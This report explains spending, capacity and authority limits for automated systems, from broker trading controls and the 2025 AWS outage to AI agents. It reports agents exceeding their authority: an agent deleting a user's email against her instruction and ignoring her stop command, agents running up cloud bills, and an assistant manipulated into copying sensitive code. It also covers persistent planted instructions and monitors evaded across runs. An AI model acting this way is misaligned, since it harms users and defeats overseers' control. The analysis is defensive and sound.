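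Other brokers set limits so high that they hardly ever applied. According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), Merrill Lynch allowed up to 5 million shares per order in a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, so one order could equal about three months of normal trading. SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges* adds that most orders from one business unit had a limit of $250 million each. Merrill Lynch's faulty orders disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014, and two stocks briefly fell by 99%. The firm paid $12.5 million, then the largest penalty under the rule. After the investigation began, it reduced some limits from 25 million shares to 50,000, which suggests that it had not needed the higher ones.

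These problems have continued. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), from the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, still has a section on the rule. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* summarizes the findings, including that some firms set unreasonable capital and credit thresholds. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* reports that the exchange fined the firm $85,000 in 2026, partly because until July 2025 it had no adequate system for recording and reviewing traders' overrides of its alerts. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*, apparently about the same settlement, adds that a predecessor firm had not applied its price check to orders that clients amended electronically, so a client could change an order after it had passed the check.

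Enforcement cases can show how controls fail, but an order that a broker blocks doesn't lead to a case, so it is hard to say how many failures like Knight's the rule has prevented.

### Cost, delay and the missing numbers

Before the SEC adopted the rule, brokers objected to its cost. The SEC estimated that 1,375 brokers would spend a total of $114.4 million initially and $112.9 million a year, or a little over $80,000 per broker in each case. Commenters thought this far too low and gave estimates ranging from $500,000 to over $2 million a year for the technology alone. The SEC replied that its figures were averages and that most brokers already had most of the controls.

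On the SEC's figures, Knight's loss would have paid for about four years of the whole industry's compliance. That comparison is much less favourable if the commenters were right, and it assumes that the rule prevents such losses. Knight was subject to the rule and lost the money anyway. But the expensive part of its failure was not connecting its existing $2 million limit and running position for the 33 Account to the router, rather than a lack of technology.

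Checks also take time, which matters to firms that trade within milliseconds. One commenter said the delay would make some small firms' trading methods unworkable. Others expected small brokers to leave the market, which would make it harder for investors to trade. The SEC conceded that the rule could reduce trading and competition but judged that ending naked access was more important. It seems right to stop anyone from imposing the risk on everyone else by skipping the checks to gain a few milliseconds.

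A harder objection to answer is that the rule sets no numerical limits. It requires "appropriate" thresholds and "reasonably designed" controls, and some brokers complained that this was vague. The SEC answered that a broker serving small investors needs different limits from one serving high-speed traders. It expects each broker to base its thresholds on the customer's business, finances and trading patterns, document the decision, and adjust the thresholds as circumstances change.

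This flexibility is reasonable, but it allowed Merrill Lynch to have limits that stopped almost nothing. A broker can test a limit by calculating how long a fault could continue before the limit took effect, and how much the broker would lose in that time. With the SEC's malfunctioning program, a $10 million limit would take effect in under two seconds, and a $1 billion limit in nearly three minutes. The broker can then weigh the possible loss against its capital and against how often the limit would interrupt legitimate trading.

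## The October 2025 Amazon cloud outage: limiting how much capacity automation can remove

If a broker's limit is too low, it delays some legitimate orders. Choosing a limit is harder for software that takes broken servers out of use, because if the limit is too low, customers' requests keep going to broken servers. On October 20, 2025, such software at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, took working servers out of use on a large scale.

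It did so in the second phase of a longer outage in AWS's Northern Virginia region. Gergely reports in *What caused the large AWS outage?* that the whole outage lasted 14 hours, that the messaging app Signal stopped working, and that Slack and Zoom had problems. The details below come mainly from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), and all times are Pacific.

### Load balancers, health checks and failover

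A load balancer distributes a service's requests among its servers. It also runs health checks, contacting each server at regular intervals and no longer sending requests to any that repeatedly fail to respond properly. For the type of load balancer involved in the outage, AWS's *Health checks for Network Load Balancer target groups* gives a default of one check about every 30 seconds. Two failures in a row take a server out of use, and five successes in a row bring it back.

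AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are groups of buildings with independent infrastructure. A load balancer usually covers several zones and has a separate address in each. The domain name system (DNS), which translates names into addresses, directs users to the zones that are working. If a zone has no healthy servers left, AWS normally fails over automatically by removing the load balancer's address in that zone from DNS, so that new requests go to the other zones. Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a transcript of a talk by two members of AWS's load-balancing team, says that AWS also checks the load balancers' own machines and removes the addresses of those that fail.

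Failover works only if the remaining zones can handle the extra load. Suppose a service receives 3,000 requests a second and has three zones that can each handle 1,500. The other two zones can handle every request if one drops out, but half the requests fail if a second one does. The AWS speakers advise customers to keep enough spare capacity to lose one zone.

### How working servers dropped out

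The outage began at 11:48 p.m. on October 19, when a fault in AWS's DNS automation deleted the address of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on. Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) lists five mechanisms that contributed to this fault, all of which AWS had added to improve reliability. AWS restored the address by 2:25 a.m., but EC2, its service for renting servers, took much longer to recover. At 5:28 a.m. EC2 was starting new servers again, but they could not communicate properly until they received their network settings, and EC2 had a backlog of these to send.

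This led to the second phase:

1. The health-check system brought new servers into use before their network settings had fully arrived. Some checks failed even though the load balancer's machines and the servers behind them were healthy.
2. The results alternated between failure and success. The automation removed machines from DNS after a failure and put them back after a success.
3. The constant changes put more load on the health-check system, which slowed down. The delayed checks then triggered automatic failover of whole zones.
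4. Failover took those zones' capacity out of use. Applications had connection errors if their remaining capacity was too small.

AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and at 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off automatic failover for these load balancers. This brought all the available healthy machines back into use and stopped the connection errors. The engineers switched failover on again at 2:09 p.m., after EC2 had recovered. For the more than four and a half hours it was off, the load balancers would not have moved traffic away automatically if a zone had really failed.

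Some servers were harder to restore. AWS's *Choosing the right health check with Elastic Load Balancing* explains that health checks can also trigger automatic server replacement. In Lambda, AWS's service for running short programs, failed checks caused servers to be terminated from 7:04 a.m. EC2 still had trouble launching replacements, so parts of Lambda did not have enough capacity until 11:27, nearly two hours after engineers switched off failover. Amazon's call-centre service depended on both Lambda and the load balancers, and people phoning its customers heard busy tones or silence.

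AWS had a similar failure the year before. *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event* (2024) describes a system that moved work away from machines whose status messages did not arrive in time. A few machines had so many small tasks that their messages became too large to process promptly, which also delayed messages from other machines. The system then marked healthy machines as unhealthy and moved their work. These moves overloaded another component, and several AWS services had errors for almost seven hours. In both outages, the automation responded to a false alarm in a way that added load and caused more failures.

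### What the velocity control would limit

AWS said it was adding a "velocity control mechanism" to its load balancers to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause a zone failover. AWS did not state the limit or say whether it applies to the capacity removed in a given time or to the total out of use at once.

This choice matters because the false alarms went on for hours. Customers had connection errors from 5:30 a.m., about four hours before engineers switched off failover. With a rate limit of one zone per hour, a load balancer with three zones could have lost two of them by 6:30, before AWS's monitoring had detected the problem. A position limit allowing only one zone to be out of use at any time would have worked however long the false alarms lasted. The name "velocity control" suggests a rate limit, which would have to be very low to give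 engineers enough time to respond.

The load balancers already had one safeguard, called "failing open", in which they ignore the check results and send requests to every server. By default, they do this only when every server in every zone fails its checks, so it would not help an application that had lost two zones out of three.

The new limit applies to each load balancer separately, so it does not cap the total capacity removed across a region, much like separate budgets for several refund agents. An application with its own load balancer and enough spare capacity can manage without the amount removed, but the limit gives less protection to an application that depends on several other services, because each of them may have lost part of its capacity.

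### The minimum that Amazon set in 2017

Amazon had already limited the removal of capacity in response to an outage of its storage service S3 on February 28, 2017. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), an employee following an established procedure tried to remove a few servers from a subsystem used for billing, but entered one part of the command incorrectly and removed many more. *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week* (King, 2017) names Slack and Trello among the products affected.

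The removed servers supported two other subsystems, one that tracked where every object was stored and one that allocated space for new ones. Both lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for many years. S3 returned to normal at 1:54 p.m., more than four hours after the command.

AWS changed the tool to remove capacity more slowly (a rate limit) and to block any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum required capacity (a position limit). Suppose someone mistakenly orders the removal of 500 servers from a subsystem that has 600 and needs 400. At ten servers a minute, a rate limit alone would give people 20 minutes to notice before the subsystem fell below its minimum. The position limit would stop the removal after 200 servers even if nobody noticed.

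A strict minimum suits this tool because the servers it removes are usually working. If the minimum blocks a removal, maintenance waits, but customers don't notice. Failover is supposed to remove servers that have stopped working, so blocking those removals can cause errors for customers. This may be why AWS did not simply announce the same minimum for its load balancers in 2025.

### A disruption budget for ten copies

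Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs on many machines, lets operators set a minimum of this kind. A service on Kubernetes usually runs as several identical copies. When an administrator needs to repair or upgrade a machine, a tool sends Kubernetes a request to evict the copies on it, and Kubernetes starts replacements elsewhere. The service's operator can set a disruption budget, which limits how many copies may be down at once because of such evictions. Kubernetes' *Disruptions* describes how this works.

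Kubernetes checks the budget at each eviction request. If A copies are available and the minimum is M, it allows the eviction only if

A − 1 ≥ M.

With ten copies and a minimum of eight, a series of requests might go like this:

| Event | Copies available before | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First eviction request | 10 | Allowed, 9 left |
| Second request | 9 | Allowed, 8 left |
| Third request | 8 | Refused |
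| A replacement becomes available | 8 | 9 available |
| Third request again | 9 | Allowed, 8 left |
| A machine running two copies breaks down | 8 | 6 left |
| Fourth request | 6 | Refused until 9 are available |

The budget limits how many copies can be down at once, but it doesn't limit the total number of evictions. If each replacement takes five minutes to become available, a tool can evict 24 copies an hour while never having more than two down. Over a long upgrade it can replace every copy several times, which is fine as long as the replacements work. If replacements stop becoming available, the evictions stop too, whereas a rate limit would let them continue. In one of Kubernetes' own examples, the cluster has no room for a replacement, and the upgrade waits until the administrator adds a machine.

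The budget can't prevent hardware failures, operating system crashes, network failures, evictions from machines that have run out of resources, or the accidental deletion of a whole machine. Copies lost in these ways still count as unavailable, as in the table. The budget also doesn't apply when a service replaces its own copies during a software update, which has separate settings, or when someone deletes copies directly. An AI agent that maintains the machines should therefore have permission to request evictions but not to delete copies. A minimum also doesn't stop an agent from starting too many servers and running up a large cloud bill, so a maximum is needed too.

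Copies that are running but failing their health checks are harder to handle. Suppose three of the ten fail, leaving seven available. By default, Kubernetes will not evict the three failing copies, so a broken service can block repairs to the machines it runs on. Kubernetes recommends a setting that always allows unhealthy copies to be evicted. But if the health checks are wrong, as they were at AWS, this setting also leaves healthy copies unprotected. It would have allowed terminations like those in Lambda, many of which the default would probably have prevented.

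### Choosing between the two errors

Any limit that stops automation from removing healthy servers that fail their checks during a false alarm also stops it from removing the same number of servers that have really failed.

Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests a second and has ten servers that can each answer 125, so it needs eight of them. Six of the ten then fail their checks. The table shows how many requests the service can answer per second under three policies.

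| Policy | If the six have really failed | If the checks are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all six | 500 | 500 |
| Keep all ten in use | 400 | 1,000 |
| Remove two and keep eight in use | 500 | 1,000 |

With a minimum of eight, the service does as well as possible in both cases. If the failures are real, half the requests go to broken servers, but the four healthy ones are already at full capacity. Removing all six would send each healthy server twice as many requests as it can handle, which might make it fail too.

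This result depends on adjusting the minimum as the load changes, so that it matches the number of servers the service needs. If the load falls to 500 requests a second at night, four healthy servers can answer all of them, but with a fixed minimum of eight, half the requests would still go to broken servers.

The example also assumes that the load balancer divides requests evenly. Many load balancers instead favour the server with the fewest requests in progress. Cui, in *Amazon Builders’ Library in Focus 6 Implementing Health Checks*, points out that a broken server that returns errors quickly can attract more requests than a healthy one. More importantly, the example assumes that broken servers only fail to answer. A server that charges customers twice or corrupts their data should be removed even if this leaves too little capacity.

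The number of failures is evidence about their cause. If one server in a hundred fails its health checks, it is probably broken, but if sixty fail within a minute, a shared cause such as the network or the health-check system is more likely. Kubernetes therefore moves work off unresponsive machines more slowly when many stop reporting. According to Huawei Cloud's *What Should I Do If a Pod Fails to Be Evicted?*, it normally uses a token bucket to clear one machine every ten seconds, and slows to one every 100 seconds when many are down. AWS's *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections* gives the default threshold for slowing down as 55% of the machines in a zone. In clusters of 50 machines or fewer, Kubernetes stops clearing machines in such a zone. If 60 out of 100 machines in a zone stop reporting, clearing them all takes 100 minutes instead of ten, so an engineer has time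 to find out whether they are really down.

Envoy, a program that routes requests between services, changes its behaviour more abruptly. According to Envoy's *Panic threshold*, when the share of available servers falls below a threshold, 50% by default, Envoy ignores the servers' health and sends requests either to all of them or to none, as the operator chooses. Sending requests to all of them suits a service that can still answer some requests when it is in trouble. If the service tends to fail completely, it is better to send none, which also spares struggling servers the extra load. The default is too low for the service in the example, because with six servers passing their checks, Envoy would send everything to those six, which can answer only 750 requests a second. A threshold of 80% would match the eight servers the service needs.

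Ignoring health checks also creates a problem that may go unnoticed. The AWS speakers in Kazuya's transcript warn that a service with a badly designed check can run for a long time with its load balancer failing open. The service works normally, but the load balancer can't move traffic away when a real failure occurs. They recommend setting an alert for this. They also advise customers to let a zone fail over before all its servers have failed, for example when fewer than half are healthy. This is good advice for real failures if the other zones have spare capacity, but it also lets a smaller number of false results take a zone out of use.

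When engineers can't tell which error they are facing, they can stop the automation and leave the system as it is. AWS did this with its DNS automation, as Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team describes in another of Kazuya's transcripts from *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The team switched the automation off worldwide on October 20 and had restored it everywhere by October 28. Meanwhile, the team could not easily add capacity, but it already had enough. Freezing a system is a good fallback if its current state is safe and likely to stay safe for a while. Freezing the load balancers at 9:36 a.m. would have kept healthy machines out of use, so engineers had to bring those machines back as well as stop further removals.

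Designers can also set separate limits for removals that are easy to reverse and those that are not. A load balancer can resume sending requests to a server within minutes, so it can reasonably stop sending them after two failed checks. Terminating a server is safe only if a replacement is available, so automation could start the replacement first and terminate the old server only once the new one passes its checks. In Lambda, this would have kept the old servers running while EC2 had trouble launching new ones, and Lambda could have used them again as soon as the checks recovered.

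## Three AI agent failures reported in 2026

In May 2026, an AI agent with full access to an AWS account rented capacity that nobody needed and ran up a bill of $6,531 in about a day. In another case that year, an accounting agent spent about $50,000 on paid calls in under an hour. In a third, an agent deleted email even though its user had told it to wait for her approval.

A service such as AWS decides what an agent may do by checking its credentials, the keys or passwords that identify it. The service has no record of what the user asked for. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes an agent's access from its intended authority, and in all three cases the agent's access far exceeded that authority.

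### The accounting agent

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultants, describes the first case, and Churchill (2026) gives the details in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. A global financial-services company used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounts. The agent reached a record containing a corrupted null (a marker for missing data), and the tool it called to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, using more paid calls each time. It made over 15,000 calls and disrupted live business transactions, though nobody had attacked it.

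The calls cost about $3.30 on average, and the agent made at least four a second. A check on any single call would have shown a small charge for work the company had assigned.

The company wanted its accounts reconciled. In Churchill's view, the agent only needed to read the ledgers and at most propose changes, but its credentials let it write directly to internal billing databases. Narrower credentials could have protected the live transactions, but they would not have reduced the bill, because the agent needed paid calls for its legitimate work too. It also needed a limit on its total spending, which it did not have. Nobody noticed the problem until the agent had run up the bill, and Churchill does not say what then stopped it.

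Churchill argues that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught this fault. Ordinary testing with damaged records might have, but a company can't test every kind of damage in advance, and a spending limit works even when nobody knows the cause.

### The deleted email

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. On February 23, 2026, she connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her real email account. She told it to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to", according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). The agent began deleting messages anyway.

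Yue had allowed the agent only to read and suggest, so she had authorized none of the deletions, even though its credentials permitted them. A cumulative limit of 20 deletions would have reduced the damage, but the agent could still have deleted 20 messages against her instructions. The correct limit was zero until she approved something. Enforcing it would have required either software around the model that refused every deletion she had not confirmed, or credentials that let the agent read messages but not delete them.

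She noticed the deletions while they were happening, much sooner than anyone noticed the other two failures. But the agent carried on when she told it to stop, and she could not stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the Mac mini to do it. A stop command sent as a message depends on the same model that is already failing to follow an instruction. A more reliable stop command would end the program or cancel its credentials, and the user should be able to send it from any device.

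The same workflow had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but the real inbox was much larger. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so the agent's software may condense earlier parts when there is too much. It appears to have dropped Yue's instruction when it did this. The test therefore could not show how the agent would handle a large inbox, where it could also delete more. The Medtronic pump had a similar weakness, since it lost its count of active insulin only after large doses.

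Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, and it replied that it did and that it had violated the instruction. The reply is weak evidence against the explanation above, because her question repeated the instruction.

### The DN42 scan

The fullest account of the third case is Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026). DN42 is a hobby network whose members practise running the technology behind the internet's main connections. On May 9, an agent asked the network's administrators to register it so that it could index the network. It said its instructions did not let it write code in shared repositories. The administrators told it to ask its operator, who gave permission.

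The agent then proposed scanning the network every hour and rented five large AWS servers, each with 48 virtual processors. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), it also repeatedly applied a template for the whole set of servers and related services, which created duplicates. Members estimated that the job could have run on a $5-a-month server.

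The scan could never have finished. *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post written with AI assistance, reports that the agent proposed to scan about 2¹²⁰ addresses. One member estimated that scanning just 2⁶⁴ of them would take on the order of a thousand years, even at 100 gigabits per second. The full range is 2⁵⁶ (about 72 quadrillion) times larger. A spending limit would have stopped the agent without anyone doing this calculation.

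Some members also quietly agreed to waste the agent's tokens and its operator's money, for example by giving it pointless calculations. They may therefore have caused part of the bill, but anyone who gives an agent a public account should expect strangers to interact with it.

The operator had allowed the agent to join the network and index it, but the AWS key gave it full access to the cloud account. The key was due to expire the following week. After that, the agent could not have used it to rent more servers, but the existing ones would have kept running. At the same average rate, a week would have cost about $46,000.

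The operator found out from charges on a payment card and shut the agent down after about 24 hours. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, cautions that these details come from Lan Tian's account and the operator's statements, which outsiders can't easily check.

The operator planned to replace the agent with one that had a restricted AWS key and could scan at no more than 100 megabits per second. The restricted key could help a great deal, depending on what it blocks. The speed limit restricts only the rate, so the agent could still send about 32 terabytes in thirty days.

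### How often agents exceed their authority

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, an October 2026 study by Zhiping Zhang and colleagues at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University, measured how often agents go beyond what their users have authorized. SmarterArticles describes the study's methods and results.

The researchers collected 44 cases from sources such as social media, news reports and legal documents, and expanded them into 286 tasks in ten areas, including shopping, finance, healthcare and software development. Each task runs in an isolated test environment where the agent can take either an authorized or an unauthorized path. An action counts as a violation if it breaks a limit the user set, even if it would otherwise be legitimate. In one case, an agent is allowed to read a developer forum to diagnose an error, but instead uses the user's account to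 post a reply containing sensitive code.

Zhang and colleagues ran the tasks on four models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) with two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses, for a total of 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. The agent took at least one unauthorized action in 19.2% of the runs. This rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the combinations.

Agents that completed more tasks were neither better nor worse at staying within their authority. More reasoning did not reliably help. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol violated its limits less often and Claude Sonnet 5 more often, but none of the differences were statistically significant after correction. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when an attacker had planted instructions (17.6%). Security measures aimed only at attackers would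 therefore miss many of these failures.

The tasks recreate situations known to tempt agents, so 19.2% is not an estimate of how often violations occur in everyday runs. The figure also doesn't measure cumulative harm, because it counts a run with one unauthorized deletion the same as a run with a thousand and does not add up losses within or across runs. If the accounting agent had permission for each of its 15,000 calls, a test like this could record no violations.

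A cumulative limit, by contrast, may allow a single action that does serious damage. *Overeager Coding Agents*, a study from earlier in 2026 that SmarterArticles also describes, gives the example of a cleanup job in which an agent deleted the only copy of a file with credentials for a live system. Operators need to limit both which actions an agent may take and how much it may do in total.

### Why an instruction is not a limit

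Instructions do influence agents. The DN42 agent asked for permission before writing code in a repository. In the October study, agents stayed within their authority in about four out of five runs, but a limit has to hold in every run.

A model takes the instructions in its prompt into account when it chooses its next action. It may lose an instruction, as apparently happened with Yue's inbox, or follow a vague one in a way the user did not expect. Other people can also add text that changes how the model applies an instruction. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Mandiant's staff told a company's internal assistant that it was taking part in authorized security testing. They gave it access to an outside account on GitHub, a site for storing code. The company had approved GitHub as a destination, and the assistant copied sensitive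 code there.

For the same reason, "spend no more than $100" in a prompt is only a request. To enforce that limit, software outside the model must track total spending and block any call that would push it over $100. The agent must also be unable to change the limit or reach the service by a route that bypasses this software.

### Why an alert is not a ceiling

AWS customers can set a budget and choose to receive an alert or have their account restricted automatically when spending exceeds it. But InfoQ reports that the billing data can be up to 24 hours old, so the restriction may come after the money has been spent. The article also describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers stole its access keys and used them to run AI models, which cost $14,000 in one day.

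If an alert is set at an amount A, the agent spends r per hour, and D hours pass between reaching A and someone stopping the agent, the total is

A + r · D.

Lowering A barely helps when r · D is large. *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* recommends a monthly budget of $50 with an email alert at $25, so that the operator finds out before the bill reaches $6,531. At its average rate, the DN42 agent would have spent the first $25 in under six minutes. If the billing data were 24 hours old, the email would have arrived when the bill was about $6,556.

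The table compares the two spending incidents, assuming that each agent spent at a steady rate.

| When the agent stops | DN42 agent ($272 an hour) | Accounting agent ($833 a minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any action that would take the total past $25 | At most $25 | At most $25 |
| 15 minutes after the total passes $25 | $93 | About $12,500 |
| 24 hours after the total passes $25 | $6,556 | The full $50,000 |

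AWS logs a request to start a server or run a model within minutes, sooner than the charge appears on a bill, so InfoQ recommends setting alerts on those requests. An alert would have come early enough to avoid most of the DN42 bill if the operator had been awake and had known what to do. Alerts would have been much less useful against the accounting agent.

Slower overspending can go unnoticed even when the data are up to date. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon spent $1.8 million using Claude for coding tasks and did not notice for nearly five months. That is roughly $12,000 a day. An alert helps only if someone has chosen a sensible threshold and responds when it is crossed, whereas a ceiling stops the spending until someone decides to continue.

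### Step caps and repeated calls

A step cap ends a run after a set number of model or tool calls. It is easy to enforce because the harness only has to count the calls. With a cap of 200 calls, the accounting agent would have spent about $670 at its average price. But the count normally resets with each run. If another program had restarted the failed job every five minutes, spending would have grown by about $8,000 an hour. The next section covers keeping a record between runs.

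A step cap is also a poor limit on actions whose costs continue after the step ends. The DN42 agent needed very few calls to rent its servers, which then cost money for as long as they ran.

Repeated-call detection can stop a loop sooner. The harness compares each call with recent ones and ends the run if, for example, the same tool receives the same arguments three times. A simple version would wrongly stop an agent that has a good reason to repeat a call, such as checking whether a long job has finished. It would also miss repeated calls that differ slightly. The accounting agent may have varied its attempted corrections, and the DN42 agent probably gave each duplicate set of servers a new name.

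It is often better to measure whether the agent is making progress. The company could have limited the accounting agent to $10 per record and required it to leave the record for a person once it reached that limit. At $3.30 a call, the agent would have moved on after the third attempt. This limit resets with every record, so the company would still need a limit on the whole job in case thousands of records were damaged.

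### Spending ceilings and purchase limits

To enforce a spending ceiling, the harness checks before each action that the amount already spent plus the most the action could cost is within the budget. For a call to a language model, it can calculate this maximum from the input length, the maximum output length and the prices. *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* lists several ways to cap spending, including budget settings in coding agents, usage limits from model providers, and a script that checks the bill every hour and can shut the agent down. The script does not enforce a true ceiling, because it can act up to an hour late, or later if the bill is out of date.

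Rented servers are harder to price because their cost depends on how long they run, but a rental that expires automatically has a maximum cost. Five servers that each cost $2 an hour and must shut down after six hours cost at most $60, so the harness can charge $60 to the budget before starting them. To extend the rental, the agent has to pay for the extra hours from the same budget.

Operators can also block expensive servers. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant whom InfoQ quotes, says that an agent that can start only small servers "caps its own damage". This restriction limits the cost of each server, but an agent that keeps applying the same template can still start any number of small ones, so the operator should also limit how many may run at once. InfoQ recommends giving each agent a separate AWS account so that such restrictions don't affect other work. Agents working for the same company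 would still need a shared budget, which a later section covers.

Payment systems can limit an agent's purchases directly, as Stripe's cards do. This works well when the price is known, because Stripe can decline the purchase before the merchant delivers anything.

A card limit works much less well for cloud services that charge after use. If the DN42 operator had given AWS a card with an all-time limit of $500, the card would have declined a charge of $6,531, but the servers would already have run and the operator would still have owed the money. A declined charge might have alerted the operator sooner if AWS had tried to collect a smaller amount first. To hold the total at $500, AWS would have had to stop the servers when the charges reached that amount, or the agent's software would have had to refuse to start them without enough money set aside for their full running time.

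## LoopHarness: keeping a record of risk from one agent run to the next

A spending limit that covers only one run resets when the next begins. Most safety monitors for agents also reset between runs, losing any signs of risk they have accumulated. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies how this affects agents that work unattended through many runs, and proposes LoopHarness, a system that keeps a record of risk from one run to the next.

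These agents work in a loop. A person sets a goal, such as maintaining a company's software. In each round, the agent looks for work in places like issue trackers and message feeds, carries out the tasks it accepts, checks the results, saves notes and decides whether to continue. Each task is a separate run. A round can include several tasks, but the experiments used only one per round.

### Small failure rates over many runs

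When a monitor starts afresh with each run, an attacker can make progress over several runs while the monitor loses the evidence from earlier ones, because the agent's notes, task list and changes to outside systems all carry over. Starting afresh does make the monitor easier to analyse, since it always begins in the same state, and it prevents a false alarm in one run from disrupting the next.

In *After the Attacker Leaves*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested personal assistants that keep memory files and scheduled tasks. A harmful instruction that an attacker planted once in either place could take effect again in later sessions. Across five leading models, the planted instructions kept working over five rounds with no measurable decline.

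Suppose a safeguard fails in a fraction ε of runs. If the failures are independent, the probability of at least one failure in N runs is

1 − (1 − ε)^N.

The arithmetic is the same as for an agent that keeps retrying after a refusal. A safeguard that is 95% effective on a single task has a 51% chance of failing at least once in fourteen runs.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Wu and colleagues point out that it is wrong for a safeguard with fixed rules, which blocks the same request every time. The formula still gives a minimum if the chance of failure is at least ε in every run, whatever happened before, but fixed rules can violate that condition too. In one of their tests, attacks succeeded against ordinary safeguards in 2.9% of series within five rounds. Independence would predict about 11% within twenty rounds, but the actual figure was 6.2% after ten rounds and did not rise further.

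Ordinary mistakes don't follow the formula well either. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models chains of 20 connected tasks involving online services. The models completed these chains 33 percentage points more often than their success rates on the separate tasks would predict. Mistakes also tend to cluster, and clustered mistakes spoil fewer runs than the same number spread evenly. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), a step in a software task was wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step, but only 3.0% of the time after a correct one.

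Both studies concern errors within a run, not attacks across runs, but they suggest that the formula forecasts poorly. It is more useful as a warning that a good result on one task is weak evidence of good results across a thousand tasks.

### When the evidence is the same either way

Starting afresh is a particular problem when someone divides a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link. Each step is routine, but together they expose confidential data. If the steps happen in three separate runs, a monitor that starts afresh each time may never check them together.

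A more capable monitor does not help if it lacks the information needed to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. Suppose an agent finds a request to delete a customer's records, with an authorization dated Tuesday. In the harmless case, the company rejected the request on Monday and approved it on Tuesday. In the harmful case, the company approved it on Tuesday and rejected it on Wednesday, and someone then resubmitted it with the old authorization. A monitor that receives the request and the authorization but not the date of the rejection cannot distinguish the two cases.

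The monitor of the agent that deleted backups had the same problem with a single action. Wu and colleagues extend the result to a series of runs. If everything the monitor receives over the series is equally probable in the harmful and harmless cases, it must raise the alarm equally often in both.

Storing the same inputs for longer would not help, because nothing in them distinguishes the two cases. The monitor needs additional evidence, such as a dated list of rejections. Wu and colleagues also prove that a monitor can be perfect if it has a record that always differs between the two cases. This is true almost by definition, and the practical difficulty is finding such a record.

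### Why a fading score only delays an attacker

A simple way for a monitor to keep some memory is to carry a risk score from run to run and let it shrink over time. Suppose a warning sets the score to 0.8, and the monitor blocks sensitive tasks while the score is at least 0.5. If the score shrinks by a tenth each run, it falls to 0.72, 0.65, 0.58, 0.52 and then 0.47. An attacker who does nothing suspicious in the meantime can try again on the fifth run.

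In general, the number of runs until the monitor stops blocking is

⌊log(ρ/θ) / log(1/γ)⌋ + 1

where ρ is the score after the warning, θ is the threshold, γ is the share of the score that remains after each run, and the brackets mean rounding down. The length of the series does not appear in the formula. If the warning comes in the first of 1,000 runs, the monitor blocks sensitive tasks in the next four and allows them in the other 995.

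If the score fades more slowly, the attacker only has to wait longer. At a loss of 1% per run, the wait is 47 runs, which takes less than eight hours if the agent starts a run every ten minutes. Unlike a dose of insulin, a forged approval still has its effect after that time.

### How LoopHarness keeps the record

LoopHarness works outside the agent's existing safeguards, which still start afresh with each run. A round goes as follows:

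1. The software checks that nobody has altered the stored notes and counters.
2. It decides which tasks to admit. A task must be within the permitted scope and may not claim more trust than its source can justify. A rejected task may return only with an authorization issued after the rejection. One signed record must cover both the action and its destination, so nobody can combine parts of two approvals.
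3. The agent carries out the admitted tasks. After each one, a component called the governor checks the limits.
4. An arbiter decides whether to accept the outcome. It applies fixed rules first, for example comparing the claimed outcome with what the agent's tools actually did, and then makes at most one call to an AI model.
5. If the arbiter accepts the outcome, the software saves the notes. It then updates the risk score, and the governor decides whether the loop may continue.

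A separate arbiter makes sense because agents often ignore evidence that something has gone wrong. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model analyse 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

The risk score follows this rule:

new score = the larger of (latest risk) and (γ · old score)

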